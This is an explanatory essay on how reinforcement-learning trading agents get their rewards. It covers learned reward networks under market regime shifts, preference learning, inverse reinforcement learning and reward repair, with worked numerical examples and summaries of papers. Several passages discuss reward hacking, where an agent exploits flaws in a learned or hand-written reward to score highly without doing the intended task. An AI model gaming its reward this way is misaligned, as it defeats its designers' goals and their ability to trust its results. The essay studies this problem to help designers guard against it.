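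Statisticians call a change in the inputs alone covariate shift. *GIFT* (2026), a robotics paper, notes that standard reward learning assumes the same distribution of behaviour in training and testing, and that a learned reward can assign misleading values to states outside its training data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a similar gap in language models, where a reward model's accuracy in predicting preferences differs between its training data and the answers of the model trained with it. The trained language model causes that shift, but the market causes the shift a price taker faces, so limiting how hard the trading agent optimises doesn't prevent it.

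Tests on language models suggest that reward models can become unreliable even after harmless changes to their inputs. *reWordBench* (2025) measures how well reward models rank answers after the text has changed in ways that should preserve its meaning. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) reports 28 such transformations and large drops in accuracy even after minor edits. Accuracy often fell below random guessing, mostly with the more adversarial transformations, and larger models were no more robust than smaller ones. Some transformations hardly affected accuracy but changed the scores drastically, which matters because a reinforcement learning agent learns from the scores.

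More encouragingly, the robotics reward model in *Rewarding DINO* (2026) lost only 0.002 in pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs it ranks correctly, when the wording of the instructions changed. Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between two rankings that runs from −1 to 1, fell by 0.018. Generalising to a new task, closing a drawer after training only on opening one, was much harder.

Rewording doesn't change the correct ranking in any of these tests. Training on paraphrases made the reward models in *reWordBench* more robust to other transformations too. The designer of a trading system could likewise train a network on one price history rescaled to several price levels, but this doesn't help when the same prices start to predict the opposite result.

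### When a rise stops predicting a gain

Suppose a price rise is followed by a 1% gain the next day in the old regime and a 1% loss in the new one. The label is the next day's percentage change multiplied by the position.

| Reward after a rise | Old regime | New regime |
|---|---|---|
| Formula, for buying | +1 | −1 |
| Frozen network, for buying | +1 | +1 |
| Formula, for selling | −1 | +1 |
| Frozen network, for selling | −1 | −1 |

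The formula's reward for buying after a rise turns negative without any adjustment, because it is calculated from the price change that actually followed. The network has to predict that change from earlier prices, and it learned to do so in the old regime. If an agent continues training on new prices with the formula, it learns to sell after a rise. With the frozen network, it receives +1 for every losing purchase, so further training reinforces buying after a rise.

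The earlier result assumed that the distribution of labels stays the same, so a perfectly fitted network no longer gives every policy the same value as the formula. Buying after every rise is now the better policy according to the network, although it is the worse one under the formula. The network is now misspecified, even though nobody has changed it.

An agent that learned to buy after rises will still do so on the first day of the new regime, whichever reward it trained on. The formula's labels record the loss, but the agent changes its behaviour only if it trains again.

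A reward network trained on both regimes averages their rewards if it can't tell them apart. If 80% of the rises come from the old regime, it outputs $0.8 - 0.2 = +0.6$ for buying in both. To give the right reward in each, it needs an input that distinguishes them, such as recent volatility.

Designers can look for such a change by comparing the network's predictions with the formula's labels as new prices arrive. In the example the gap is 2 percentage points, so it would show within a few days even if daily returns had a standard deviation of 1%. Real patterns are much weaker. If the average change after a rise went from +0.1% to −0.1%, with the same standard deviation, the gap would reach two standard errors after about 100 days that follow a rise, or about 200 trading days if half of all days follow a rise.

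*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, recommends similar monitoring for language models, in which engineers track the distribution of scores and look for examples with an unusually high reward but weak independent validation. A trading designer can use the formula's labels for that validation.

### How a formula goes stale

A formula continues to measure the same quantity, but that quantity can stop serving the investor. Suppose an investor wants an annual volatility of about 10%, and the designer approximates this with the mean-variance reward and a risk penalty of $\lambda$. For an asset with a daily mean of $m$ and standard deviation of $s$, the position with the highest expected reward is

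$$k = \frac{m}{2\lambda s^2}.$$

With $m = 0.05\%$, $s = 1\%$ and $\lambda = 4$, the agent invests 62.5% of the account, and its annual volatility is 9.9%. If the market calms and $s$ falls to 0.5% while $m$ stays the same, $k$ rises to 2.5, so the agent borrows to hold 2.5 times the account's value, and its volatility doubles to 19.8%. The trade-off between return and variance in the reward is the same, but $\lambda$ matched the investor's limit only in the old market.

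The constants in the expert labels have a similar problem. In the *R-DDQN* version of Min-Max with $c = 2$, buying scores higher than staying out only if a steadily rising price gains more than 1%. In the calm regime described earlier, where the daily standard deviation is 0.7%, about 48% of five-day price changes are smaller than 1% in either direction. In the crisis regime, where it is 2.5%, only about 14% are, so the same threshold filters out far fewer moves. The horizon $m$ can also become outdated, for example if trends that used to last two weeks start to reverse after two days.

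A designer can write some of this adjustment into the formula, as Duong and Huynh do by raising the drawdown penalty when expected market volatility rises. Such a rule still can't adjust when the investor retires and needs a steady income. An updated reward network can't either, because it is trained on labels that come from the same formula.

### The claim of real-time adaptation

*A Self-Rewarding Mechanism in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Trading Strategy Optimization* claims that its reward adjusts "in real-time based on direct market feedback". But the printed algorithm computes rewards and updates the reward network only during training, on prices up to the end of 2020, and the paper describes no updates during the test from 2021 to 2023. The trained agent picks the action with the highest estimated value $Q$ without using the reward network, so removing that network before the test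 would not have changed its trades.

During training, the "market feedback" comes from historical data. The agent goes through the same fourteen years 100 times, including the 2008 crisis but not 2021. The memory holds 1,000 steps, or about four years of trading days, so by the end of training its examples come from roughly 2017 to 2020. This gives recent years more influence on the last updates, which may help if the next year resembles them. But a designer could get the same effect with formula labels.

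Agents with an updated reward network earned more in the test than agents with a frozen one. Updating the network less often led to lower returns, though the decline wasn't steady. In one group of schedules, returns went from 284% to 267%, then 238%, and back up to 263% as updates became rarer. Neither result is evidence of adaptation to the test market, because no reward network influenced any trades there. The differences come from what the agents had learned by the end of 2020. The researchers list real-time adaptation to sudden market shifts as future work.

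A designer could continue training in a live market, but the rule of taking the higher reward would slow adaptation. In the example, the outdated prediction of +1 for buying is higher than the new label of −1, so it remains the training target. The new labels are sure to reach the network only when the agent sells.

Such sales would be rare. The paper lists a "greedy" setting of 0.9, which probably means the agent picks a random action 10% of the time, in which case it would sell after about one rise in thirty. The memory would also take four years to replace its old examples, since live trading adds only one step a day. This reward adjusts quickly when an action becomes better than predicted but slowly when it becomes worse, so it is slowest to adjust in a crash.

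### Retraining and the wait for labels

A simpler approach is to retrain the reward network regularly on recent formula labels. With $m = 5$, each day's Min-Max labels for all three actions are available after five trading days, at no cost. Human labels require paying for new judgements, and people whose experience comes from the old regime may apply its lessons to the new one.

The five-day delay is short compared with the time needed to average out noise. Suppose a network estimates the average label for a pattern from its last $n$ occurrences, of which the latest $d$ come from the new regime. If the true average changed by $\Delta$ and individual labels have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the expected squared error is

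$$\Delta^2\left(1-\frac{d}{n}\right)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

The first term comes from outdated labels and the second from noise. For a change from +0.1% to −0.1%, $\Delta$ is 0.2, and $\sigma$ is about 1. The typical errors, in percentage points, are:

| Occurrences since the change | Using only those occurrences | Using the last 500 occurrences |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
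| 200 | 0.07 | 0.13 |

After 10 occurrences, the estimate based almost entirely on the old regime is still more accurate. The short-window estimate becomes more accurate after about 26, if the designer knows when the change happened. Even after 50, its typical error is larger than the true average of 0.1%.

*The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* (Capponi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the best training window also depends on the model. Complex models need long histories, which include outdated regimes, while simple models can be trained on recent data alone. In tests on three decades of US industry portfolios, choosing the model and the window together improved out-of-sample $R^2$, the share of the variation in returns that a forecast explains, by 14% compared with fixed windows and regime-switching models. The gains were large in recessions. Since $R^2$ is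 usually tiny for returns, a 14% gain may be small in absolute terms. The result favours a simple design for a reward network that has to adapt quickly, whereas the label formula needs no training window.

*Regime-Aware Portfolio Management via Retrieval-Augmented LLM-Guided Expert Switching* (Asadi and Safabakhsh, 2026) also illustrates the danger of following recent results too closely. It compares three ways of choosing between five agents trained with different algorithms. The first keeps one agent throughout, and the second switches to whichever agent did best over the last five days. The third, the paper's own method, finds past periods that resemble the present, and a language model then chooses an agent based on how each did in those periods.

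| Market | One fixed agent | Best over the last five days | Chosen from similar past periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrencies | 68% | 69% | 71% |
| Shares | 26% | 33% | 34% |
| Currencies | 3.2% | −0.4% | 4.3% |

Following the latest winner lost money on currencies, probably because five days of currency returns are mostly noise. In the other two markets, it did nearly as well as the new method.

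The fixed-agent baseline looks too weak. On shares, each of the five agents earned between 28.9% and 38.2% on its own, more than the 26% that Asadi and Safabakhsh report for the best fixed agent. The best single agents also earned more than the new method on shares and on cryptocurrencies (76.2%). An investor wouldn't have known in advance which agent to pick, so coming close to the best one is still useful. However, each figure comes from a single run.

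The method must also avoid using labels before they are available. It records how each agent performed in the five days after a given date, but it can use any record dated before the current day. If the records included test days, yesterday's record would contain returns from the next four days. The paper mentions storing only training days, which would limit the problem to the start of the test.

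### Agents that respond to the regime

Asadi and Safabakhsh adapt the policy and leave the agents' rewards unchanged. Raj (2025), in *Adaptive and Regime-Aware RL for Portfolio Optimization*, changes the reward as well, but by formula. A hidden Markov model, which infers an unobserved regime from market data, supplies the probability $\rho_k$ of each regime $k$. These probabilities become part of the agent's state and enter the reward:

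$$R_t = \frac{\mu_t - \text{trading cost}}{\sqrt{\sum_k \rho_k \gamma_k \sigma_k^2}}.$$

Here $\mu_t$ is the portfolio's expected return averaged over the regimes, $\sigma_k^2$ is its variance in regime $k$, and $\gamma_k$ is a risk weight that the designer chooses. If the weights are 1 for a calm regime and 3 for a crisis, and the standard deviations are 0.7% and 2.5% as before, the reward for the same expected gain falls by 63% as the probability of a crisis rises from 10% to 90%. Like Singha's discount for uncertainty, the division also shrinks the penalty for an expected loss, in this case when a crisis is likely. The agent can avoid this by holding Treasury bills instead.

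Raj reports Sharpe ratios of 1.07 to 1.43 for three agents with regime information and 0.12 for one without. That last agent also used a different training algorithm, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of regime information. Raj tested the reward by removing its limits on extreme values, its trading costs and its periodic resets of capital, but didn't remove its regime weights.

The simulation is also far from a real market. The three regime-aware agents ended with between $10^{12}$ and $10^{15}$ dollars, while an equal split between assets ended with 43 dollars. Average returns did not differ significantly between regimes at the 5% level ($p = 0.077$). Raj also assumes that the probabilities of switching between regimes stay constant, so the agent is prepared for moves between known regimes but not for a new one.

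*RegimeFolio* (2025) sorts the market into regimes by expected volatility and uses them to make forecasts and choose portfolios, though it doesn't present its method as reinforcement learning. On 34 large US shares in 2020–2024, it reports forecast errors up to 20% lower than those of models that ignore regimes, and Sharpe ratios more than 0.5 higher. These results support giving a reward network information about the regime, since such a network also makes forecasts, but the paper doesn't test a reward network.

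In *MetaTrader*, Yuan, Pan and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence on retraining. They kept the reward fixed as the portfolio's daily return and adapted only the policy. They trained agents on Chinese and US shares up to the end of 2018 and tested them over three years from April 2019. In a second version, they updated each agent after every test year on that year's prices. They did the same for StockFormer, an earlier reinforcement learning method, and FactorVAE, a forecasting model.

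| Method and market | Return without updates | Return with yearly updates | Final wealth, updated ÷ not updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaTrader, China | 144% | 184% | 1.16 |
| MetaTrader, US | 130% | 158% | 1.12 |
| StockFormer, China | 124% | 146% | 1.10 |
| StockFormer, US | 98% | 126% | 1.14 |
| FactorVAE, China | 96% | 107% | 1.06 |
| FactorVAE, US | 90% | 102% | 1.06 |

Updating helped in all six cases. The results for the two reinforcement learning methods are averages over ten random seeds, and the gains are several times the variation between seeds. But these results come from one three-year period and from datasets of only 88 Chinese and 86 US shares. On a larger set of 587 Chinese shares, MetaTrader returned 52%, compared with 15% for the market.

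MetaTrader also prepares its agent for regimes that haven't occurred. It alters the price history by turning the largest daily gains into losses, reversing longer trends and speeding up price movements. When it estimates the value of an action, it takes the lowest result across the real next day and the altered ones. This method depends on having a reward formula. If a share rises by 2% in the record and falls by 2% in an altered version, the formula gives buying +2 and −2. A reward network that predicts from prices up to today would give the same reward in both cases, because those prices are the same.

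Adding the altered histories to the initial training raised the updated agent's return in China from 166% to 184%. Using them in the yearly updates as well cut the return to 84%. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the altered prices no longer matched recent market patterns.

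## Labels from human judgement, and what still has to be specified

The reward networks in the 2024 papers learned from formulas, so at best they reproduced a goal that someone had already written down. Human judgement can supply a goal without a formula, because an investor who can't put a number on a risk penalty may still know at once which of two account histories they would rather have had.

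Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, made this case with simulated robots and video games. One goal was a backflip, which is easy to recognise, but it isn't clear what formula would reward it. A person watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and picked the better clip in each pair. About an hour of this feedback was enough to train the backflip. On standard tasks, people took three to five seconds per comparison, and agents learned most of the tasks without the built-in reward, using at most five hours of human time. On some tasks, they outperformed agents trained on that reward. Liu and colleagues similarly point out that, with language models, comparing two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one.

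The case for human labels is weaker when a judgement depends on a forecast. People can judge a backflip from a short clip, but the results in a short trading record are mostly luck. If two strategies have independent returns, the same 15% annual volatility, and annual Sharpe ratios of 1 and 0, the better one earns more in a given month only about 58% of the time. An investor can therefore contribute more by judging which risks are acceptable than which trades were skilful.

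### Learning from comparisons

Christiano and colleagues turn choices into rewards with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating scores from paired comparisons. If two records have total rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$, the probability that a person prefers the first is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_1-R_2)}} .$$

The predicted probability of each choice depends only on the difference between the two total rewards. If an investor picks the steadier of two accounts 73% of the time, the model gives that account a total reward about 1 point higher, because $\ln(0.73/0.27) \approx 1$. Training adjusts the reward network to minimise the cross-entropy between its predicted probabilities and people's choices. Meanwhile, the agent trains on the network's output, and people compare clips of the agent's latest behaviour.

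In the model, inconsistent answers imply a weak preference, but they could also come from a careless labeller. Liu and colleagues describe a common extension that multiplies the difference $R_1 - R_2$ by a reliability parameter $\beta$. A 60% preference then fits a difference of 0.4 with $\beta = 1$, or 4 with $\beta = 0.1$. Christiano and colleagues instead assume that people answer at random 10% of the time, so a 90% preference implies a difference of 2.8 instead of 2.2. The size of these differences matters most when the designer adds the learned reward to a hand-written one.

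The length of the records can reverse which action the network scores higher. In the Monday example, buying gains 2% in nine weeks out of ten and loses 6% in the other, and the investor counts each percentage point lost as four. If the investor compares one week of buying with one week of staying out, they prefer the week of buying 90% of the time. A network given only Monday's information then learns to score buying 2.2 higher than staying out, although the investor's average score for buying is −0.6.

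Comparing ten-week records reverses the result. About 65% of them contain at least one losing week, and a single loss brings the investor's total to $9 \times 2 - 24 = -6$. The investor therefore prefers staying out in 65% of comparisons, and the fitted reward is higher for staying out too. Labels on single weeks don't capture how much the losses matter, even if the investor answers honestly.

### Learning from demonstrations

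Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from what an expert does. Ng and Russell published one of the first papers on it in 2000. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes the early method as looking for the reward under which the expert's policy outperforms other policies by the widest margin. The margin is necessary because a reward of zero for everything makes any behaviour optimal. Later methods mostly assume that experts make mistakes but choose better actions more often. In the usual version, the probability of a sequence of actions is proportional to the exponential of its value, the same assumption the Bradley–Terry model makes about comparisons.

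*G-Learner and GIRL* (Dixon and Halperin, 2020) adapted this approach to retirement saving. Its G-learner is a version of Q-learning that penalises departures from a reference policy. GIRL infers the reward behind a G-learner's trades. It computes the policy the G-learner would follow under a guessed reward, and the probability that this policy would produce the observed trades. It then adjusts the guess to raise that probability.

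Leukam, Koffi and Djagba (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Portfolio Optimization with a Financial Goal*, applied both algorithms to an investor who is saving for a car. The reward for each quarter is

$$r_t = -c_t - \lambda E\big[(\hat{P}_{t+1}-V_{t+1})^2\big] - \text{trading costs},$$

where $c_t$ is the investor's contribution and $V_{t+1}$ is the portfolio's value in the next quarter. The target $\hat{P}_{t+1}$ is $(1-\rho)B_t + \rho\eta W_t$, where $B_t$ is a benchmark and $W_t$ is the portfolio's current value. A designer fixes this form, and GIRL estimates only four parameters. Leukam and colleagues simulated a market with 99 risky assets, let a G-learner with known parameters trade in it, and gave the resulting trades to GIRL.

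| Parameter | Simulated investor | GIRL's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for missing the target, $\lambda$ | 0.002 | 0.0012 |
| Trading-cost weight, $\Omega$ | 1.1 | 1.01 |
| Desired growth factor, $\eta$ | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Weight on current wealth, $\rho$ | 0.5 | 0.4 |

GIRL underestimated the main penalty by 40%, yet the portfolio built from its estimates had a Sharpe ratio of 0.483, compared with 0.481 for the original portfolio. The original parameters define the simulated investor's goal, so any departure from them is an error, although Leukam and colleagues describe the new parameters as optimised. Some of the errors offset one another. For example, if the benchmark and the portfolio are both worth 1,000, the target is 1,150 with the original parameters and 1,200 with the estimates. Such similar results suggest that little can be learned about the individual parameters from the trades.

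GIRL was also tested under ideal conditions, because it assumed the same algorithm that had produced the trades and received the expected returns as inputs. *Systematic Review on Reinforcement Learning in the Field of Fintech* (2023) suggests modelling top human investors as G-learners, inferring their aims and offering clients a service that outperforms those investors. The experiments with simulated agents don't show that this would work, because human investors may not make decisions the way a G-learner does.

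### Imitating five trading strategies

Orra, Choudhary and Thakur (2026), in *Learning Stock Trading Policies via Barycenter-Based Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, learn from five experts at once: two momentum strategies, one that compares moving averages, one that profits if unusually large price moves reverse, and an agent trained with PPO. Their method, BRaG, weights each expert by its Sharpe ratio and gives no weight to those with a negative ratio.

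It then combines their behaviour into a barycentre, a kind of average of the market states and trades in their records. This can produce a strategy that none of the experts uses. For example, if one expert always buys ten shares and another always sells ten in the same situation, their equally weighted barycentre is to make no trade.

The agent learns to imitate this barycentre by competing with a second network, the discriminator, which estimates the probability $D$ that a trade came from the agent instead of the barycentre. The agent's reward is $-\ln D$, so a trade earns 0.11 if $D$ is 0.9 and 2.3 if $D$ is 0.1. If the imitation becomes perfect, $D$ is one half everywhere and every trade earns 0.69. The reward then doesn't distinguish good trades from bad ones, so training produces a policy but no description of what the experts wanted.

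In a second stage, the agent trains on a hand-written reward, the portfolio's percentage return after costs. Throughout, a separate rule adjusts trades that might breach a drawdown limit. Orra and colleagues used prices from 2010 to 2020 for imitation and from 2021 to 2023 for the second stage, then tested the agent on prices from January 2024 to September 2025. The table gives cumulative returns over those 21 months and the highest Sharpe ratio among the other methods. Returns for the learning methods are averages over five runs.

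| Market | Buy and hold | Best other method | BRaG | Sharpe ratio, best other | Sharpe ratio, BRaG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 30.6% | 42.5% | 54.0% | 1.41 | 1.47 |
| United Kingdom | 8.6% | 43.9% | 64.2% | 1.38 | 1.63 |
| India | 16.1% | 23.2% | 34.1% | 0.85 | 1.04 |
| Taiwan | 51.4% | 95.4% | 106.8% | 1.61 | 1.73 |

BRaG led in all four markets, but its largest lead in Sharpe ratio was 0.26. The standard error is about 0.5, under the same assumptions as for the oracle's feedback, which Goluža and colleagues tested over a similar period.

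The researchers also removed one stage at a time in the US test. The agent earned 33.5% with the hand-written return alone, 42.4% with imitation alone and 54.0% with both. This favours the learned reward, at least as a way to start training. But removing the imitation stage presumably also removed eleven years of training data, so some of the gain may come from the extra data.

Four experts are formulas, and no person made any of the experts' trades. A fifth formula, the Sharpe ratio, determines how much each expert counts. Weighting the experts equally instead lowered the return to 48.5%. Orra and colleagues acknowledge that relying on predefined rules is a limitation.

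### What the designer still has to choose

Human judgements would avoid that dependence on formulas, but the designer would still have to choose the labels, a model of how the labeller chooses, a network and a set of data. Learning the reward therefore seems to move the work of specification into these choices. Each choice can be wrong, and an agent that searches for high rewards tends to find the errors.

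| Choice | A possible mistake in trading | A way to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | A fund pools clients who want different levels of risk | Fit a separate reward for each group |
| Model of the labeller | The learner takes a gloomy forecast for fear of risk | Ask about bets with stated odds |
| Network | Its inputs leave out cash that the investor will need | Compare accounts that differ only in cash |
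| Data | All the comparisons come from calm years | Include records that contain a crash |

More data reduce fitting errors, and a larger network can represent more goals, but even together they don't make these choices unimportant, because Armstrong and Mindermann prove that behaviour alone can't separate what people want from how they make decisions.

They describe a person as a pair: a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, which is a rule that turns any reward into a policy. The learner sees only the resulting policy $\pi = p(R)$. For any policy and any reward, some planner connects the two. Suppose an investor always sells after a share falls by 5%. At least three explanations fit every trade:

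- The investor values selling after a fall for its own sake and chooses perfectly.
- The investor wants nothing at all and sells out of habit.
- The investor values the opposite behaviour and always chooses what they like least.

Watching the investor in more markets doesn't rule out any of the three. The learner also has no safe policy, because for every policy, some possible reward makes the loss at least half as large as the worst loss any policy could cause under any reward.

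Scientists often choose the simplest of several theories that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't help here, because a program that describes the investor's behaviour needs only a few more lines to produce any of these odd explanations. A reasonable account has to describe the investor's real goals and biases, which takes more lines. Reversing both the goal and the planner also gives an account about as simple as the true one. This part of the argument is less secure than the first, because simplicity depends on the programming language used to measure it, and they call their main claims here semi-formal.

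Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people share assumptions that let them recognise one another's mistakes. For example, nobody would seriously believe that an investor is trying to lose money. But they argue that a learner can't obtain these assumptions from behaviour, so a designer has to supply them.

The problem remains even when every explanation is sensible. Under a standard mean-variance rule,

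$$\text{share in stocks} = \frac{\text{expected return above the risk-free rate}}{\text{risk aversion} \times \text{variance}} .$$

Suppose an investor keeps half their money in stocks with a volatility of 20% (a variance of 0.04). A risk aversion of 3 and an expected return of 6% would explain this choice, since $0.06/(3 \times 0.04) = 0.5$, but so would a risk aversion of 2 and an expected return of 4%. Both explanations also predict that the investor would cut the holding to 25% if the variance doubled, so observing their reaction to volatility wouldn't show which one is correct.

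Suppose the true risk aversion is 3, but the learner infers 2. If it uses its own forecast of 6%, it puts $0.06/(2 \times 0.04) = 75\%$ of the money in stocks. In a 40% crash, the investor loses 30% instead of 20%. GIRL avoids this ambiguity in the savings experiment only because it takes the expected returns as given, but a real investor's expectations don't appear in a trading record.

Asking an investor to choose between stated bets can reveal their risk aversion when their trades can't. For example, the choice could be between a certain gain of 5% and a coin toss that pays +30% or −10%. The toss has a mean of 10% and a standard deviation of 20%, so under the same rule it is worth a certain $10 - 2 \times 3 = 4\%$ to someone with a risk aversion of 3, who would take the certain gain, and 6% to someone with a risk aversion of 2, who would take the toss. Stating the odds removes the investor's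 private forecast from the question, although answers about imaginary bets may differ from behaviour with real money.

### How wrong a model of the labeller can be

Every model of human choice is an approximation, but its errors don't necessarily do harm. Christiano and colleagues used a very simple model and still trained an agent to do backflips. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) observe that the standard models of experts are wrong in most applications. They look for the exact conditions under which each model's errors are tolerable, which would tell a designer how realistic the model needs to be. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) continue this work.

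Random mistakes are usually easier to tolerate than systematic ones, because they cancel out over many answers. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, warns that ignoring a teacher's systematic bias could lead to poor inferences about what the teacher wants. For example, investors who overreact to losses would all push the learned reward in the same direction.

Even an unbiased person may not judge behaviour the way the learner assumes. The Bradley–Terry formula, as Christiano and colleagues use it, assumes that people compare the total reward in two clips. A 2022 study by Knox and colleagues, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* discusses, found that people's choices are predicted better by regret, which measures how far decisions fell short of the best available ones, than by total reward.

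In trading, it matters a great deal whether investors judge decisions or results. Suppose one account takes a good bet and loses 3%, and another takes a reckless bet and gains 3%. An investor who judges decisions prefers the first account. A reward model trained on the assumption that investors judge results would treat the loss, or some other feature of the first account, as desirable. The designer can reduce this confusion by telling investors what to judge and showing them the odds as well as the outcome.

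### Asking again as the agent changes

Human labels have an advantage over formula labels because people can correct the learned reward during training. Christiano and colleagues collected new comparisons while the agent trained, rather than relying on a fixed set, and found that this prevented it from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. If an agent discovers a worthless way to score highly, people see the behaviour and reject it, and the next version of the reward network gives that behaviour a lower score.

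New comparisons can fill gaps in the data, but the learner interprets them with the same model of the labeller. In the Monday example, an investor who keeps comparing single weeks will choose the week of buying 90% of the time, so more comparisons only increase the learner's confidence in the wrong answer. Some exploitation is also hard to see. People can judge a backflip in seconds, but they might spend years approving a strategy like the invented fund, which gains 1% in most months until it collapses.

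When a reward is learned from people, the designer still has to make important choices, and optimisation can exploit mistakes in them. This doesn't mean a hand-written formula would be better, because a formula also contains choices that can be wrong, and an agent exploits those too.

Learning a reward from human labels helps when the questions it raises are easier to answer correctly than the question of how to write the reward by hand. An investor may find it easier to compare two ten-year account histories, one of which includes a crash, than to choose a risk penalty. They can also give new answers after retiring, when their goal has changed. Learning the reward helps much less when the investor can already state the goal, such as profit after known costs, or when the labels depend on guessing which trades will succeed. When another formula supplies the labels, learning the reward doesn't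 make the goal any easier to specify.

### Repairing a formula instead of replacing it

Designers often combine a formula with human judgement by writing a reward, training an agent, looking at what it does and editing the reward by hand. Booth and colleagues examined this practice in a 2023 paper on the perils of trial-and-error reward design, and named two dangers in the title, overfitting and invalid task specifications. A designer who keeps editing until one agent behaves well may have fitted the reward to that agent, so the same formula could fail with a different training algorithm. Experts in reinforcement learning face this risk too, because each edit responds only to the behaviour they have seen.

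Preference-Based Reward Repair, the method in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, replaces the manual edits with comparisons. It keeps the hand-written reward and adds a learned correction $g$:

$$\hat{r}(s,a,s') = r_{\text{hand-written}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s').$$

Here $s'$ is the state that follows the action. The method trains an agent on the current reward, and people compare the agent's behaviour with that of a reference policy. A neural network then learns the correction from all the comparisons so far, and the cycle repeats. Where the hand-written reward agrees with people's choices, training pushes the correction towards zero. Where they disagree, training is biased towards lowering the reward for the rejected behaviour instead of raising it for the preferred one. The method weakens both biases over time in case the assumptions behind them are wrong.

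The Monday example shows why this can work with few comparisons. The hand-written reward is profit, and the reference policy is staying out. Over ten weeks without a loss, buying earns 20 points, and the investor agrees that this beat staying out, so nothing needs correcting. Over ten weeks with one loss, buying still earns 12 points of profit, but the investor gives it −6 and prefers staying out. The two records differ only in the losing week, so the learned correction should apply to weeks of that kind. A correction of −18 for that week would reproduce the investor's score exactly. A network that learned the reward from scratch would also have to learn from the comparisons that gains are good.

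The researchers tested the repair method on traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and a small grid world, each with a hand-written reward known to cause reward hacking. They compared it with learning a reward from scratch and with other ways of using or correcting the hand-written reward, averaging each result over three random seeds. After two rounds of corrections, repair performed much better than every alternative on three tasks and matched learning from scratch on traffic control. By the end, it matched or beat every alternative on all four tasks. Its results were also more stable on three of them, while other methods sometimes got worse as they received more comparisons. Repair kept its advantage even when the reference policy was a network with random starting weights.

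These results support starting from a formula when the designer has a roughly sensible one, as trading designers usually do. But the researchers generated the comparisons from the true reward with the Bradley–Terry model instead of collecting them from people. The method assumed the same model when it learned from them, so the experiments don't test what happens when the model of the labeller is wrong. The repaired rewards were also imperfect. On the insulin task, training an agent on the repaired reward for longer than during the repair process eventually made the patient's results worse.
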